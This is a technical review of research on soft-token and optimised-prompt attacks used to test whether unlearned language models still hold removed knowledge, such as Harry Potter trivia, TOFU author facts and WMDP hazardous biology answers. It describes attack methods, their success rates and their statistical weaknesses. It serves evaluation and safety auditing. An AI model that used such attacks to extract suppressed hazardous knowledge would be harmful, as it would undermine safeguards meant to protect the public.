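That last possibility depends on how the researchers combined the scores of several attempts. They call the measure cumulative but define it as the minimum ROUGE-1 score over a set of responses. By that definition, a score of 0.5 would be a strong result, because even the worst reply to each question would share about half of the reference's words. But a cumulative measure, as they use the term for the Harry Potter questions, would take the score of the best reply. "Minimum" is probably a slip, though the appendix is unclear. If they did use the best reply, the attacked models had many chances to match the wording, while plain prompting may have had only one.

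### Many tries against one

The Harry Potter scores have the same difficulty in a clearer form. If every try has a probability $p$ of giving the right answer, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one right answer in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, and one correct answer in 20 tries is enough, it gets credit for nearly two thirds of the questions ($1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$). With 100 tries, it gets credit for 99.4%. A 1% chance per try becomes 18% after 20 tries and 63% after 100.

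Tries along a single optimisation run are not independent, so the formula overstates the effect there. When the researchers score 20 points in a run of 100 steps, neighbouring evaluations are five steps apart. At a step size of 0.001, each number in a soft token moves by at most 0.005 between them. Inputs this close will often lead to the same text or nearly the same. If all 20 texts were identical, 20 tries would be no better than one, and a 5% chance would stay at 5%. The real chance in this example lies somewhere between 5% and 64%, and the published results do not show where.

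The original Llama 2's 34.5% is what Schwinn and colleagues call a one-shot accuracy, so when they say the attacked model comes close to the original, they are comparing the best of many replies with a single reply. They did not attack the original model or sample from it repeatedly. They also did not run the same test on a model that had never seen the answers. No such Llama 2 exists for Harry Potter, but for TOFU they could have used the Llama 2 they started with.

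Running the attack on a model without the knowledge would also show how much of the score comes from hallucination, meaning confidently invented answers. Schwinn and colleagues did not test this, and they say the limitation is common in work on such attacks.

### Sampling without any soft tokens

One comparison in the paper does give a plain method many tries. Schwinn and colleagues asked the unlearned model each question 100 times without an attack and let it choose its words at random from the ten most likely tokens at each point. They varied the temperature $T$, a setting that divides the logits before the softmax:

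$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature makes lower-ranked tokens more likely. If the top token leads the runner-up by 3 in logits, it is 20 times as likely at a temperature of 1 but only 4.5 times as likely at 2. The model can then produce an answer that unlearning has pushed just below the top.

| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
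| Questions answered at least once | 7.3% | 12.7% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 9.1% |

At the best temperature, sampling reached 27.8%, about two questions out of 55 fewer than the best soft-token attack, which reached 30.9%. (No whole number of answers out of 55 gives 27.8%. The nearest is 15, or 27.3%.) Combining the two methods raised the score to 38.2%, or 21 questions, two more than the original model answered in its single attempt.

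A score above the original model's suggests that the measure can overstate what a model knows. Unlearning cannot have added to the model's knowledge of Harry Potter, so the excess must come from the extra attempts, and some of the 30.9% probably does too.

Sampling still supports the broader argument that unlearning left knowledge in the model. It adds neither vectors nor an opening to the question, so the answer could not have leaked in through them. If the model produced names like "Aragog" this way, the knowledge was plainly still in its weights. This may be the cleanest evidence in the paper for that argument, but it also means that the soft tokens were hardly needed to show it.

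In their earlier version, Schwinn and colleagues also give the average success rate of a single try, which was 3.6% for sampling. If every question had the same 3.6% chance on each of 100 independent samples, the model would have answered about 97% of the questions at least once, but it answered just over a quarter. A few questions must therefore have had a good chance of being answered, and most almost none. If the average belongs to the run at a temperature of 2, the model gave about 200 correct replies in 5,500, spread over some 15 questions, or an average of 13 per 100 tries on each of those. This pattern would fit a model that has kept some facts and lost others, but it would also fit one that can guess some answers easily and others not at all.

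Soft tokens averaged 9.7% correct answers, counting only attacks that produced the affirmative reply. Including failed attacks would lower the figure further. The 9.7% is a fairer comparison with the original model's 34.5%, since both refer to one reply per question. Plain prompting gave 3.6%, so soft tokens nearly tripled the rate of correct answers. That is a real effect, but it closed only about a fifth of the gap that unlearning had opened.

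### Other attacks on unlearned models

Schwinn and colleagues found that shared vectors also worked on questions that were not used to optimise them. Two other groups centred their experiments on this kind of test and got mixed results.

The larger study is by Che and colleagues. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3, saved each model at eight points during the process and added one published model, for 65 in all. They tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing yields 25%. Their soft tokens replaced the embeddings of a fixed line that introduces the questions ("The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about biology"), and they limited how far the vectors could move. They optimised the soft tokens on 64 questions set aside for attacks, using 600 forward and backward passes through the model. All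 their attacks were universal, which they say lets them attribute success to eliciting knowledge rather than forcing answers.

Llama 3 scored 70% before unlearning, and the best model from each method scored between 24% and 32%. Che and colleagues then ran eleven attacks on each. Five changed only the wording of the prompt, and six, the soft-token attack among them, changed embeddings, activations or weights. The strongest of these six brought the scores back to these levels:

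| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Under the strongest of the six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 57% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 71% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 36% |
| None (original Llama 3) | 70% | 71% |

The most effective attacks fine-tuned the weights, so these figures give an upper limit for soft tokens but little information about what they achieved by themselves. Che and colleagues also attacked the original model, a control that the Harry Potter experiment lacks, and it gained one percentage point (last row). The large gains on unlearned models therefore do not come from a general improvement that attacks would produce in any model.

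A comparison across the 65 models is stronger evidence that soft tokens reveal knowledge left in the model. The soft-token attack tended to work well on the same models as attacks using ordinary text. If the soft tokens were simply forcing answers, there would be little reason for their success to track that of readable prompts, which cannot contain the answers to unseen questions.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited three models (two from Google's Gemma family and Llama 3) to replace true facts with false ones, for instance by giving an athlete the wrong sport. They then optimised soft tokens to bring back the correct answers for half of the edited facts and tested the same tokens on the other half. Averaged over four soft prompts, the tokens recovered little on most tasks and models.

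The exception was Gemma 2 with the edited athletes. There are three sports, so guessing gives 33%. The soft tokens recovered over 60% of the original answers for some versions of the edit and under 40% for others. The versions differed in which parts of the network the researchers allowed to change. The more vulnerable edits changed components chosen for their effect on the model's final output. These tend to lie in later layers, where the model retrieves a fact that earlier layers have already looked up. Edits to the layers that look up the fact were more resistant, but so were edits to the whole network, which complicates the explanation.

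The finding rests on one model out of three, so it is suggestive at best. Still, the same procedure, with the same number of facts, succeeded against edits that had probably left the stored fact alone and failed against edits that had gone deeper. One would hope for this result from a useful test, since an attack that could extract anything from any model would have succeeded against both. Guo and colleagues' failed attacks also show that an edited model can withstand soft tokens, at least when the vectors must work on facts other than those used to make them.

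Real text can have similar effects. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) optimised a suffix of ordinary tokens to make a model more likely to produce unlearned knowledge about a subject, such as J. K. Rowling. Adding the suffix recovered the knowledge in 54% of questions, even when the attacker had no access to the unlearned model. The suffix was optimised for the unlearned knowledge itself, so this test lacks the safeguard on which Schwinn and colleagues rely. But a readable suffix used for many questions has far less capacity than unconstrained vectors to supply the answers itself.

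The most recent figures come from *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), which tests four newer or stronger methods, including NPO and RMU, on the same 1% of TOFU that Schwinn and colleagues used. Adversarial prompts in ordinary language recovered the targeted information at average rates between 72.8% and 84.3%. A language model scored each reply by how much it gave away. The model without unlearning reached 87.5% on the same prompts, so the four methods lowered the rate by between 3 and 15 percentage points.

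## The case that soft tokens can produce any text

A correct answer under attack is evidence of retained knowledge only if a model without that knowledge would have been less likely to produce it. Bayes' rule states the point exactly. For an auditor who wonders whether a model has kept or lost an answer, a successful attack changes the odds like this:

$$\frac{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{lost}\mid\text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{kept})}{P(\text{lost})}\times\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{kept})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{lost})}$$

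If an attack succeeds on every model, the last fraction equals 1 and the attack leaves the auditor's odds unchanged. Chen and colleagues argue that this is true of soft-token attacks, and they tested the claim on models that could not have held the answers. Because an attack that always succeeds might still take more effort on some models, they also measured the effort.

### An audit that counts soft tokens

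Chen and colleagues first describe an ideal auditor, an "oracle", who examines an unlearned model and the forget set and always decides correctly whether those records were in the training data. For exact unlearning, an auditor who knows the training data can do this by checking the data. Other auditors can only give a score between 0 and 1, for example when a company removes harmful text from a model that somebody else trained.

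The soft-token auditor computes such a score with the help of the model as it was before unlearning:

$$s = A_{STA}(f_u,\ D_{forget},\ f_{ft})$$

Here $f_u$ is the unlearned model, $D_{forget}$ is the forget set, and $f_{ft}$ is the fine-tuned model that has not unlearned it. The auditor attacks both models with the complete answers as target texts and counts how many soft tokens each answer needs. If the answers are harder to get from $f_u$ than from $f_{ft}$, the auditor concludes that the unlearning was effective.

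The number of soft tokens an unlearned model needs has to be compared with the numbers for the fine-tuned model and a never-trained model. If the never-trained model needs no more soft tokens than the fine-tuned one, the unlearned model's count is not evidence of whether it kept or lost the information.

Chen and colleagues were testing an audit of their own design, not one proposed by Schwinn and colleagues, who counted correct answers and never compared how many soft tokens different models needed.

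### Nine versions of each model

For the main experiment they used TOFU's largest forget set, which has 400 questions about 20 invented authors. They attacked nine versions each of Llama 2 and Llama 3: one never trained on the authors, one fine-tuned on all of them, and seven unlearned ones. The unlearning methods included gradient ascent, gradient difference, training to answer "I don't know", NPO, knowledge distillation (training a model to match another model's output probabilities) and two combinations. The figures are the average number of soft tokens over all questions, with five runs per question, and the standard deviations.

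| Version | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 3.07 ± 3.25 | 3.11 ± 3.15 |
| Fine-tuned on the authors | 2.95 ± 3.35 | 3.21 ± 3.19 |
| "I don't know" | 3.40 ± 3.20 | 3.33 ± 3.09 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.34 ± 3.97 | 3.21 ± 3.87 |
| Gradient difference | 3.06 ± 3.34 | 3.11 ± 3.40 |
| Knowledge distillation | 3.08 ± 3.31 | 3.12 ± 3.17 |
| NPO | 3.11 ± 3.27 | 3.12 ± 3.27 |
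| NPO with gradient difference | 3.15 ± 3.24 | 3.16 ± 3.16 |
| NPO with knowledge distillation | 3.23 ± 3.62 | 3.24 ± 3.57 |

The never-trained model and the fine-tuned model needed almost the same number of soft tokens. On Llama 2 the never-trained model needed 0.12 more, and on Llama 3 it needed 0.10 fewer, although the audit relies on it needing more.

Chen and colleagues compared every pair of versions within each model family using Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true averages were equal. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 before claiming a difference. The lowest p-value was 0.509, between the Llama 2 version trained to answer "I don't know" and the fine-tuned one.

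The strongest part of Chen and colleagues' case is that a model never trained on the invented authors yields the same sentences about them as easily as the unlearned and fine-tuned models do. Poor unlearning can't explain this result. It might explain why the unlearned models resemble the fine-tuned model, and Chen and colleagues largely accept that the unlearning methods don't work, noting that simple paraphrasing defeats most of them.

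The version trained to answer "I don't know" needed the most soft tokens in both families, though the differences are too small to rely on. If the number of soft tokens needed depended on how much knowledge a model retained, we would expect this version to need few, since training a model to refuse doesn't necessarily remove what it knows. Perhaps the extra soft tokens were needed to overcome the refusal.

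### How large a difference the test could miss

Chen and colleagues showed that the attack works on models without the knowledge by carrying it out, so that claim needs no statistics. The further claim that the number of soft tokens carries no information about what a model knows does depend on the t-tests, which support it much less strongly.

Failing to find a statistically significant difference does not show that two things are equal. The pair with the lowest p-value, 0.509, had a gap of 0.45 soft tokens. This implies a standard error of about 0.68 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.9 fewer soft tokens to 1.8 more. The results are therefore compatible with an unlearned model that needs 60% more soft tokens than the fine-tuned one. To support a claim of equality, researchers would choose the largest difference they consider negligible and show that the whole interval lies within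 it. If that limit were half a soft token, this interval would exceed it in both directions.

The p-value also seems too high for an experiment of this size. Given the standard deviations in the table, about 47 values per model would produce a p-value of 0.509, but the forget set has 400 questions. With 400 values per model and the same spread, the p-value would be about 0.05, and with all 2,000 runs it would be about 0.00001. Using all 2,000 runs would exaggerate the evidence, because five runs on one question are not independent. Even 0.05 would be unremarkable as the lowest p-value among 36 comparisons within a family. Still, the finding of "no significant difference" depends heavily on how the researchers counted their data.

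A paired test would have been better than Welch's test, which treats the two sets of results as independent samples even though every model got the same questions. If a long answer takes eight soft tokens on any model and a short one takes one, that variation between questions inflates the standard deviation and can hide a small, steady difference between models. A paired test removes this variation by subtracting one model's count from the other's on each question. The results suggest that this would matter. With nine independent samples and equal true averages, the 36 pairwise comparisons would normally give at least one fairly small p-value, but the lowest was above 0.5. The averages are closer together than independent samples should be, probably because the shared questions raise or lower all of them together.

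The count is also coarse, because the attack doubles the soft tokens after each failure. The count can only be 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, so an answer that needs five soft tokens scores 8. Nearly all the standard deviations in the table exceed the averages, which means most answers took one or two soft tokens and a minority took many. For example, if half the answers took one, 20% took two, 15% took four, 12% took eight and 3% took sixteen, the average would be 2.94 and the standard deviation 3.23, close to the published figures. The hardest 3% of answers would then contribute a sixth of the average.

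How hard an answer is to produce may also have little to do with the model's knowledge. One or two soft tokens were enough for every answer at 10,000 steps, so the extra tokens needed at 3,000 steps made up for slow or stuck optimisation and had little to do with how much information the answer required. With the longer limit, the number of tokens needed barely varies, so it can't be used to tell the models apart.

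An auditor could get a finer measure by using a single soft token and recording how many steps each answer takes, or how much loss remains after a fixed number of steps. If the weights make a true answer easier to produce, these measurements might show it. The published averages don't rule this out, though they make it unlikely that counting soft tokens will reveal a large effect.

### The Harry Potter prompts

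The results on *Who's Harry Potter* are weaker. Chen and colleagues used the example passages published with the model and 20 trivia prompts with completions that Llama 2 had written. They attacked the unlearned model in three prompt formats because it seemed sensitive to the format. Its replies often started with two line breaks, and they suspected that its training had tied it to a format in which two line breaks separate the prompt from the answer.

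| Model and prompt format | Soft tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearned Llama 2, plain prompt | 4.63 ± 3.69 |
| Unlearned Llama 2, two line breaks added | 6.50 ± 5.13 |
| Unlearned Llama 2, chat format | 4.12 ± 5.53 |
| Llama 3, plain prompt | 5.61 ± 6.32 |

No pair differed significantly. But the test lacks the comparison the audit needs, between the unlearned model and the same model before unlearning. Chen and colleagues left out the original Llama 2 because it had generated the completions. Llama 3 is a poor substitute because it is a different model and was surely trained on text about Harry Potter. The test also lacks a model that was never trained on such text, so it cannot show that the attack works without the knowledge. The completions may also have been unusually easy for the unlearned model, since the model it came from had generated many of them.

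Three prompts needed all 16 soft tokens. Excluding them lowers the average number needed from 4.63 to 4.05 with the plain prompt, from 6.50 to 4.60 with line breaks, and from 4.12 to 1.61 in chat format. Removing three prompts would lower the chat-format average that much only if the full set had about 17, but Chen and colleagues describe it as having more than 20. With so few prompts, even a large difference could fail to reach significance in a t-test. The choice of format changed the average by up to 2.4 soft tokens, about five times the largest effect of any unlearning method on TOFU, so repeat audits should keep the format fixed.

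### Strings that no model has seen

An invented author's biography resembles other biographies, so a model never trained on it can still use the usual patterns of such text. Chen and colleagues removed this help by using random target text. They drew each character with equal probability from the 94 printable ASCII characters (letters, digits and punctuation). There are about $10^{296}$ possible strings of 150 such characters, so the chance that the training data contained the ones they drew is negligible. The model also cannot predict the next character from those before it.

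This time the input contained only soft tokens, with no question, and the optimisation could run for up to 3,000 steps per soft token. A single soft token made the model write 150 random characters, and this worked for all five strings of that length. Ten soft tokens produced more than 400 characters. Limited computing power kept Chen and colleagues from trying more, so these figures are not upper limits. Ten times as many soft tokens gave less than three times as much text, but it is unclear whether a general rule relates the number of soft tokens to the length of the text.

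Not every run worked. If the loss stopped falling about a quarter of the way through, the researchers restarted with a different random seed, up to ten times per string. On TOFU, they instead doubled the number of soft tokens when a run failed. An answer recorded as needing four soft tokens might therefore have needed only one with a better random seed, which is another reason to doubt that the number of soft tokens measures what a model lacks.

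The weights can't have supplied a random string. They turn the input vector into text, but the content comes from the optimisation, which can store a lot of information in the thousands of adjustable numbers that make up one soft token. Text produced under a soft-token attack therefore doesn't prove that the model's weights contained that information. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use the success of such an attack to declare an unlearning method ineffective. They don't claim that the methods work.

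Their models all came from the Llama family and had 7 or 8 billion weights. They expect larger models to behave the same way because a model's expressive power grows with its size. That is a reasonable guess about the attack's power, but it is less obvious that the comparison between models would stay the same, because a larger model might also retain facts more strongly and so show a clearer difference between facts it has learned and facts it hasn't.

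### Looking for a trace in the vectors

Two attacks that need the same number of soft tokens might still produce different vectors. If vectors that draw on stored knowledge look different from vectors that produce the text without it, an auditor could inspect the vectors instead of counting tokens. Chen and colleagues collected all the successful single-token attacks on TOFU and trained a classifier to separate those made for the never-trained model from those made for the fine-tuned one. The classifier could fit its training vectors, but it did not decisively assign vectors from the unlearned models to either class.

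This result is weak. The researchers labelled the unlearned models' vectors as belonging with the fine-tuned model's, which assumes that unlearning leaves a trace, but an audit is supposed to determine whether it does. If unlearning had worked, the vectors should resemble the never-trained model's, and the label would be wrong. The classifier may also have failed because it had memorised its examples, which is plausible given Kuratov and colleagues' finding that many unrelated vectors can produce the same passage. Chen and colleagues present the attempt as a direction for further work.

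### From "are" to "can be"

Chen and colleagues' conclusion is limited because they used the complete answer as the target. The optimisation had access to the answer on every model, so the fraction in Bayes' rule is 1 in their experiments. Schwinn and colleagues optimised only an affirmative opening, so the fraction must be very large for a name as unusual as "Aragog", but it might be close to 1 for a common first name. Chen and colleagues could have measured it on TOFU by giving their never-trained models the opening "Sure, the answer is" and counting the correct answers.

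Chen and colleagues worded their claims more carefully in the later version. In the preprint of February 2025, they wrote that soft-token attacks "are an inadequate tool for auditing unlearning" and "misrepresent the effectiveness of the unlearning methods". In the version published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, they wrote that the attacks "can be an inadequate tool" and limited the claim about eliciting any information to "a strong auditor setting". They ended by advising that such attacks "must be used carefully to effectively audit unlearning". They also acknowledged in this version that Schwinn and colleagues had used an affirmative target.

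The later wording fits the experiments much better. The experiments establish that an auditor who supplies the full answer and searches without limits learns nothing from a successful attack. They don't rule out that a weaker auditor, who withholds the answer or restricts the search, could learn something. The title still states without qualification that soft-token attacks "cannot reliably audit unlearning".

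Some readers have accepted the broad version of the claim. *SoK* concludes that the adversarial vectors inject the knowledge and so produce false positives. It also describes Schwinn and colleagues' attack as optimising towards the ground-truth response, though their target texts left the answers out. *SoK* still holds that gradient ascent suppresses knowledge without removing it, based on other evidence, such as models that answer correctly when asked only part of the original question.

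Optimised attacks do not always control a model's output, either. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025), an audit study with the same first author as the soft-token paper, compared several attacks for recovering unlearned answers and scored the replies by their word overlap with the correct ones. Attacks that put a prefix before the question generally did better than optimisation-based ones such as Soft-GCG, and on TOFU no attack changed the scores much. An attack that could force any answer should have scored far higher than the others. The ability that Chen and colleagues demonstrated evidently depends on the target text and the length of the search.

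### Limiting what the attacker can put in

The same worry applies to optimised prompts made of real tokens. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined an attack by Łucki and colleagues, who had optimised a prefix of 100 real tokens on fewer than ten questions. With that prefix, an unlearned model answered nearly 55% of the biology questions in WMDP correctly. There are just under 1,300 of these questions with four options each, so Feng and colleagues estimate the information needed to specify the correct answers as

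$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}$$

A prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 can hold $100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500$ bits, which is enough in principle to store all the answers. The number of bits needed is even lower, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right.

A prefix with room for the answers doesn't necessarily contain them, though. The optimisation used the correct options for only ten questions, which amount to 20 bits. To show that injection happens, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them. They then used this model and seven of the questions to optimise a prefix, and gave the prefix to the original small model, whose score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

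The researchers attributed the rise to knowledge that the prefix had introduced. But the original model had not unlearned biology, so it may have known more than its score of 39.9% suggests, and the prefix may have helped it handle multiple-choice questions. Another of their results points to this explanation. With an optimised prefix, accuracy was 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the four letters, but only 26.3% when they checked an answer the model had to write out. A prefix that had injected or recovered the facts should have helped with both.

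Feng and colleagues propose a principle of "minimal information injection": a test of unlearning should give the model as little new information as possible. They recommend that researchers state an injection budget, measured in bits for instance, and keep every attack within it. Real tokens make such a budget easy to calculate. They also support a stricter test that earlier researchers had devised for memorised text, the adversarial compression ratio. For a text $y$ and the shortest prompt $x^*$ that makes the model produce it exactly, the ratio is

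$$\text{ACR} = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

with both lengths in tokens. If five real tokens bring out a passage of fifty, the prompt is too short to contain an arbitrary passage of that length, so the model must have supplied much of it. Chen and colleagues' count resembles the denominator of this ratio. With soft tokens it loses its meaning, because a single one can contain the whole passage.

A limit on soft tokens has to restrict the numbers inside them. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which tests defences against harmful requests, reports that unrestricted embedding-space attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods". The researchers therefore let the attacker change only a share of the numbers in each embedding. In Gemma 2, for example, a 3.125% share is 112 of the 3,584 numbers. Varying the share let them compare defences that an unrestricted attack would have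 defeated equally. Restricting how far the vectors move would not have helped, because the vectors in successful attacks had hardly changed in length or direction. Nobody has yet applied the restriction on numbers to Chen and colleagues' nine versions, where it might distinguish the never-trained model from the fine-tuned one.

### Evidence from the procedure

Chen and colleagues also doubt whether any test of a finished model can show that its owner has removed a record. They cite earlier work in which training with or without a certain record could produce the same final model, depending on the random seed. Someone who examines only that model cannot tell whether its training included the record, and if the record left no influence, there is nothing to unlearn. They suggest that auditors may instead have to rely on verified or attested procedures, which check what the owner did to the model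 rather than its later output.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that even retraining from scratch cannot demonstrate unlearning to an outside observer, so developers have to design unlearning to produce evidence that others can check. It reports that this is possible without weakening privacy. Its tests for leaks used attackers who see only a model's outputs and try to infer which records were in its training data. It leaves attackers who adapt to the method to future work.

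## How much of the answer the soft tokens themselves can carry

When an unlearned model gives the right answer under attack, the information in that answer came from the weights, the soft tokens or a lucky guess. These sources can be compared in bits. Specifying an outcome of probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a model that gives the right answer a probability of one half is one bit short of certainty, and a model that gives it a probability of one in a thousand is about ten bits short. Soft tokens can supply the missing bits only if they can hold that many and the target text contains them.

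### The upper limit for one vector

Kuratov and colleagues derive a limit from the size of a vector in computer memory. A soft token of $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each can take at most $2^{db}$ different values. Under greedy decoding a frozen model turns each value into one fixed text, so a single soft token can lead to at most $2^{db}$ texts. A vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens allows $|V|^L$ texts of length $L$. All of them can be within reach only if $|V|^L$ does not exceed $2^{db}$, and taking logarithms gives

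$$L \le \frac{d\,b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

An embedding in Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama model tested, has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes 16.97 bits, so one embedding can encode at most about 1,931 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has the same vocabulary and embeddings twice as long, so its limit is about 3,862 tokens.

The limit applies to arbitrary text. A model can write much longer text if it can predict most of that text, for example when a soft token makes it count up from one.

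A model may also be unable to tell apart two vectors that differ only in their last few bits. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, allow for this. If all embeddings lie within a radius $r$ and the model can't distinguish values closer than $\varepsilon$, then $m$ soft tokens can lead to at most

$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

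different texts. The longest length at which every text is reachable therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of soft tokens. Past that limit, each further token cuts the largest possible share of reachable texts by a factor equal to the size of the vocabulary. So it isn't literally true that soft tokens can produce any text, since most very long texts are out of reach. In tests on seven models, Meyer and colleagues found that even their tightest bounds were about 5 to 11 times higher than what optimisation achieved. An answer of one or two sentences is far below either figure.

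### What one vector held in practice

Kuratov and colleagues tested how much of this capacity a model can use by optimising single vectors for passages of increasing length from PG-19, a collection of old books. They counted a length as successful if the model reproduced at least 99% of the tokens correctly. Llama-3.1-8B managed 1,568 tokens and failed at 2,048, the next length they tried. For texts made of words drawn at random from a list of 100,000, one vector was enough for 792 tokens. *Memory Tokens* (2025) reports the same kind of exact reproduction from one learned vector, in several languages and subject areas.

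A model can guess some of a book without help, so the length of the text overstates what the vector contributes. Kuratov and colleagues correct for this in two ways. The token gain is the number of tokens the model predicts correctly with the vector minus the number it predicts correctly without it. The information gain measures how much less uncertain the model becomes about the text:

$$C_H = H_{LM} - H_{LM+mem}$$

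Here $H$ is the sum of $\log(1/P)$ over all the tokens, computed once without the vector and once with it. If the vector raises the probability of a token from 1/8 to 1/2, the information gain rises by two bits, even if the model's most likely token stays the same.

| Model and text | Longest text, in tokens | Token gain | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, books | 1,568 | 1,094 ± 128 | 4,866 ± 547 |
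| Llama-3.1-8B, new fan fiction | 1,568 | 1,072 ± 169 | 4,769 ± 623 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random words | 792 | 623 ± 97 | 4,541 ± 759 |
| Pythia-1.4B, books | 160 | 158 ± 29 | 793 ± 143 |
| Pythia-1.4B, new fan fiction | 192 | 153 ± 28 | 777 ± 133 |
| Pythia-1.4B, random words | 139 | 144 ± 18 | 1,108 ± 136 |

The columns don't describe exactly the same texts. For Pythia-1.4B, an older and smaller model, the average token gain on random words is larger than the length of the longest text it reproduced. Subtracting one column from another therefore doesn't show how much the model predicted by itself.

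Kuratov and colleagues give the information gain in bits. The unit needs checking because the software for training such models usually takes natural logarithms, which give nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a stricter method and found a gain of 4,391 over an average of 1,438 tokens, or 3.05 per token. If that figure is in bits, Llama-3.1-8B was on average at least as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. In nats, the number of equally likely tokens would be 21, which is implausibly high for a model of this size reading ordinary books.

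*Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) reports an uncertainty of about 2.3 per token for the same model and book collection, but doesn't name the base of the logarithm. If the unit is nats, this is 3.3 bits, close to Kuratov and colleagues' figure, which appears to be in bits already. The comparison is rough because the passages differ in length.

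One vector in Llama-3.1-8B therefore supplied about 4,900 bits, or 7% of the 65,536 bits that its 4,096 numbers occupy in memory. That is slightly more than one useful bit per number. Kuratov and colleagues measure use by dividing the token gain by the upper limit in tokens, which gives 28%. Their figure is higher because the limit is calculated at 17 bits per token, while the vector needs to supply only a few bits for each token of a book.

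A model can meet the 99% threshold and still fail to reproduce a passage when it writes freely. Kuratov and colleagues scored each token with the correct text before it, a method called teacher forcing, whereas a model writing freely has to continue from its own mistakes. Tarasov and colleagues found that the remaining errors fell mostly on the first or second token, after which free writing went wrong altogether. In their main comparison, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 99.96% with teacher forcing and 40% without it. The scores without it varied so widely that some passages must have been reproduced almost completely and others hardly at all.

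Tarasov and colleagues then lengthened the text one token at a time, continuing only when the model reproduced everything so far. This procedure produced the 1,438 tokens mentioned above, all of which the model could write freely. The original estimate of how much a vector can hold was therefore roughly right.

### Old books and new fan fiction

The table's results for books and fan fiction bear most directly on the dispute over unlearning. The Pythia models were trained on PG-19, the source of the books, and the Llama models had probably seen the books too. None of the models can have seen the fan fiction, because Kuratov and colleagues chose 21 stories published after October 2024, some of them set in the world of Harry Potter. Yet a vector held about as much of the fan fiction as of the books. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average for books was 97 bits higher, which is less than the standard error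 of the difference (about 117 bits, if each average rests on 50 texts).

This supports Chen and colleagues' view that an attack can make a model produce a text it wasn't trained on, but it is weaker evidence that stored knowledge makes no difference to the attack. A model trained on a book only once or twice may retain very little of it. If it had memorized the passages, it would have been less uncertain about them at the start, and more of their tokens would have fit into the same 4,900 bits. Knowledge of English already has this effect, which is why a vector holds about twice as many tokens of a book as of random words.

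TOFU's fine-tuned models repeat their answers almost word for word, so they differ from a model that merely had a book in its training data. The same comparison on TOFU, measured in bits, might show a difference that did not appear with the books.

Mezentsev and Oseledets also tested passages that the model had written itself. They used two vectors and made the model produce the whole text in a single pass, so it couldn't build on the words it had already written. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 724 tokens of fan fiction, books and its own writing, and 512 tokens of random words. Its own writing was no easier to reproduce than other prose. They suggest that the method relies mostly on low-level patterns among tokens and doesn't make full use of the model's ability to predict language.

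They also generated several continuations of the same opening passage and optimised vectors for each. These vectors lay closer together than vectors for equally similar texts with different openings, although the opening was never in the input or the target. So even when the target is the complete text, the vectors seem to encode something about the context in which it would occur. For the unlearning dispute, this means a single vector may both prepare the model for a subject and store an answer. *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) continues this line of work.

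### More vectors, more text

Chen and colleagues' experiments with random strings did not make clear how the length of the text depends on the number of soft tokens. Other experiments suggest that the two grow roughly in proportion. Kuratov and colleagues got 512 tokens from one vector in Llama-3.2-1B and 7,168 from sixteen, or fourteen times as many. Chen and colleagues probably saw a smaller increase because their computing power was limited.

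Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, had already studied the relation systematically. Fort took a context of random tokens, added an adjustable vector to the embeddings of the first $a$ of them, and optimised it for 300 steps so that the model would continue with a random target text. No limit applied to the size of the adjustment, so each altered embedding was in effect a soft token. The length $t_{max}$ at which the success rate dropped to one half followed a simple rule:

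$$t_{max} = \kappa\,\frac{f\,a}{n}$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the numbers in each embedding that the attacker may change, and $n$ is the number of contexts in which the same adjustment has to work, each with its own target text. The constant $\kappa$ depends on the model, and was 24 output tokens for the smallest Pythia model, 128 for Pythia-1.4B and 105 for the larger Pythia-2.8B. Across the Pythia models, the attacker had to control between 15 and 25 bits of input for every bit of output.

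The rule also explains much of why attacks that use real tokens are weak. In the smallest model, Fort needed about eight real tokens to determine one output token, while a single altered embedding determined 24. Choosing a real token gives the attacker fewer than 16 bits, whereas an embedding in that model has 8,192. Per bit, the real tokens were about two and a half times as efficient.

The $n$ in the denominator matters for universal attacks, where many questions share the same soft tokens. In Fort's experiments, which went up to eight contexts, the amount of text the soft tokens could determine was divided among the contexts. If the rule also held for 400 questions, one soft token in Pythia-1.4B shared by all of them would determine about a third of a token per question. An attacker whose targets contained complete answers could then not store them all in that soft token.

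### What the two kinds of target supply

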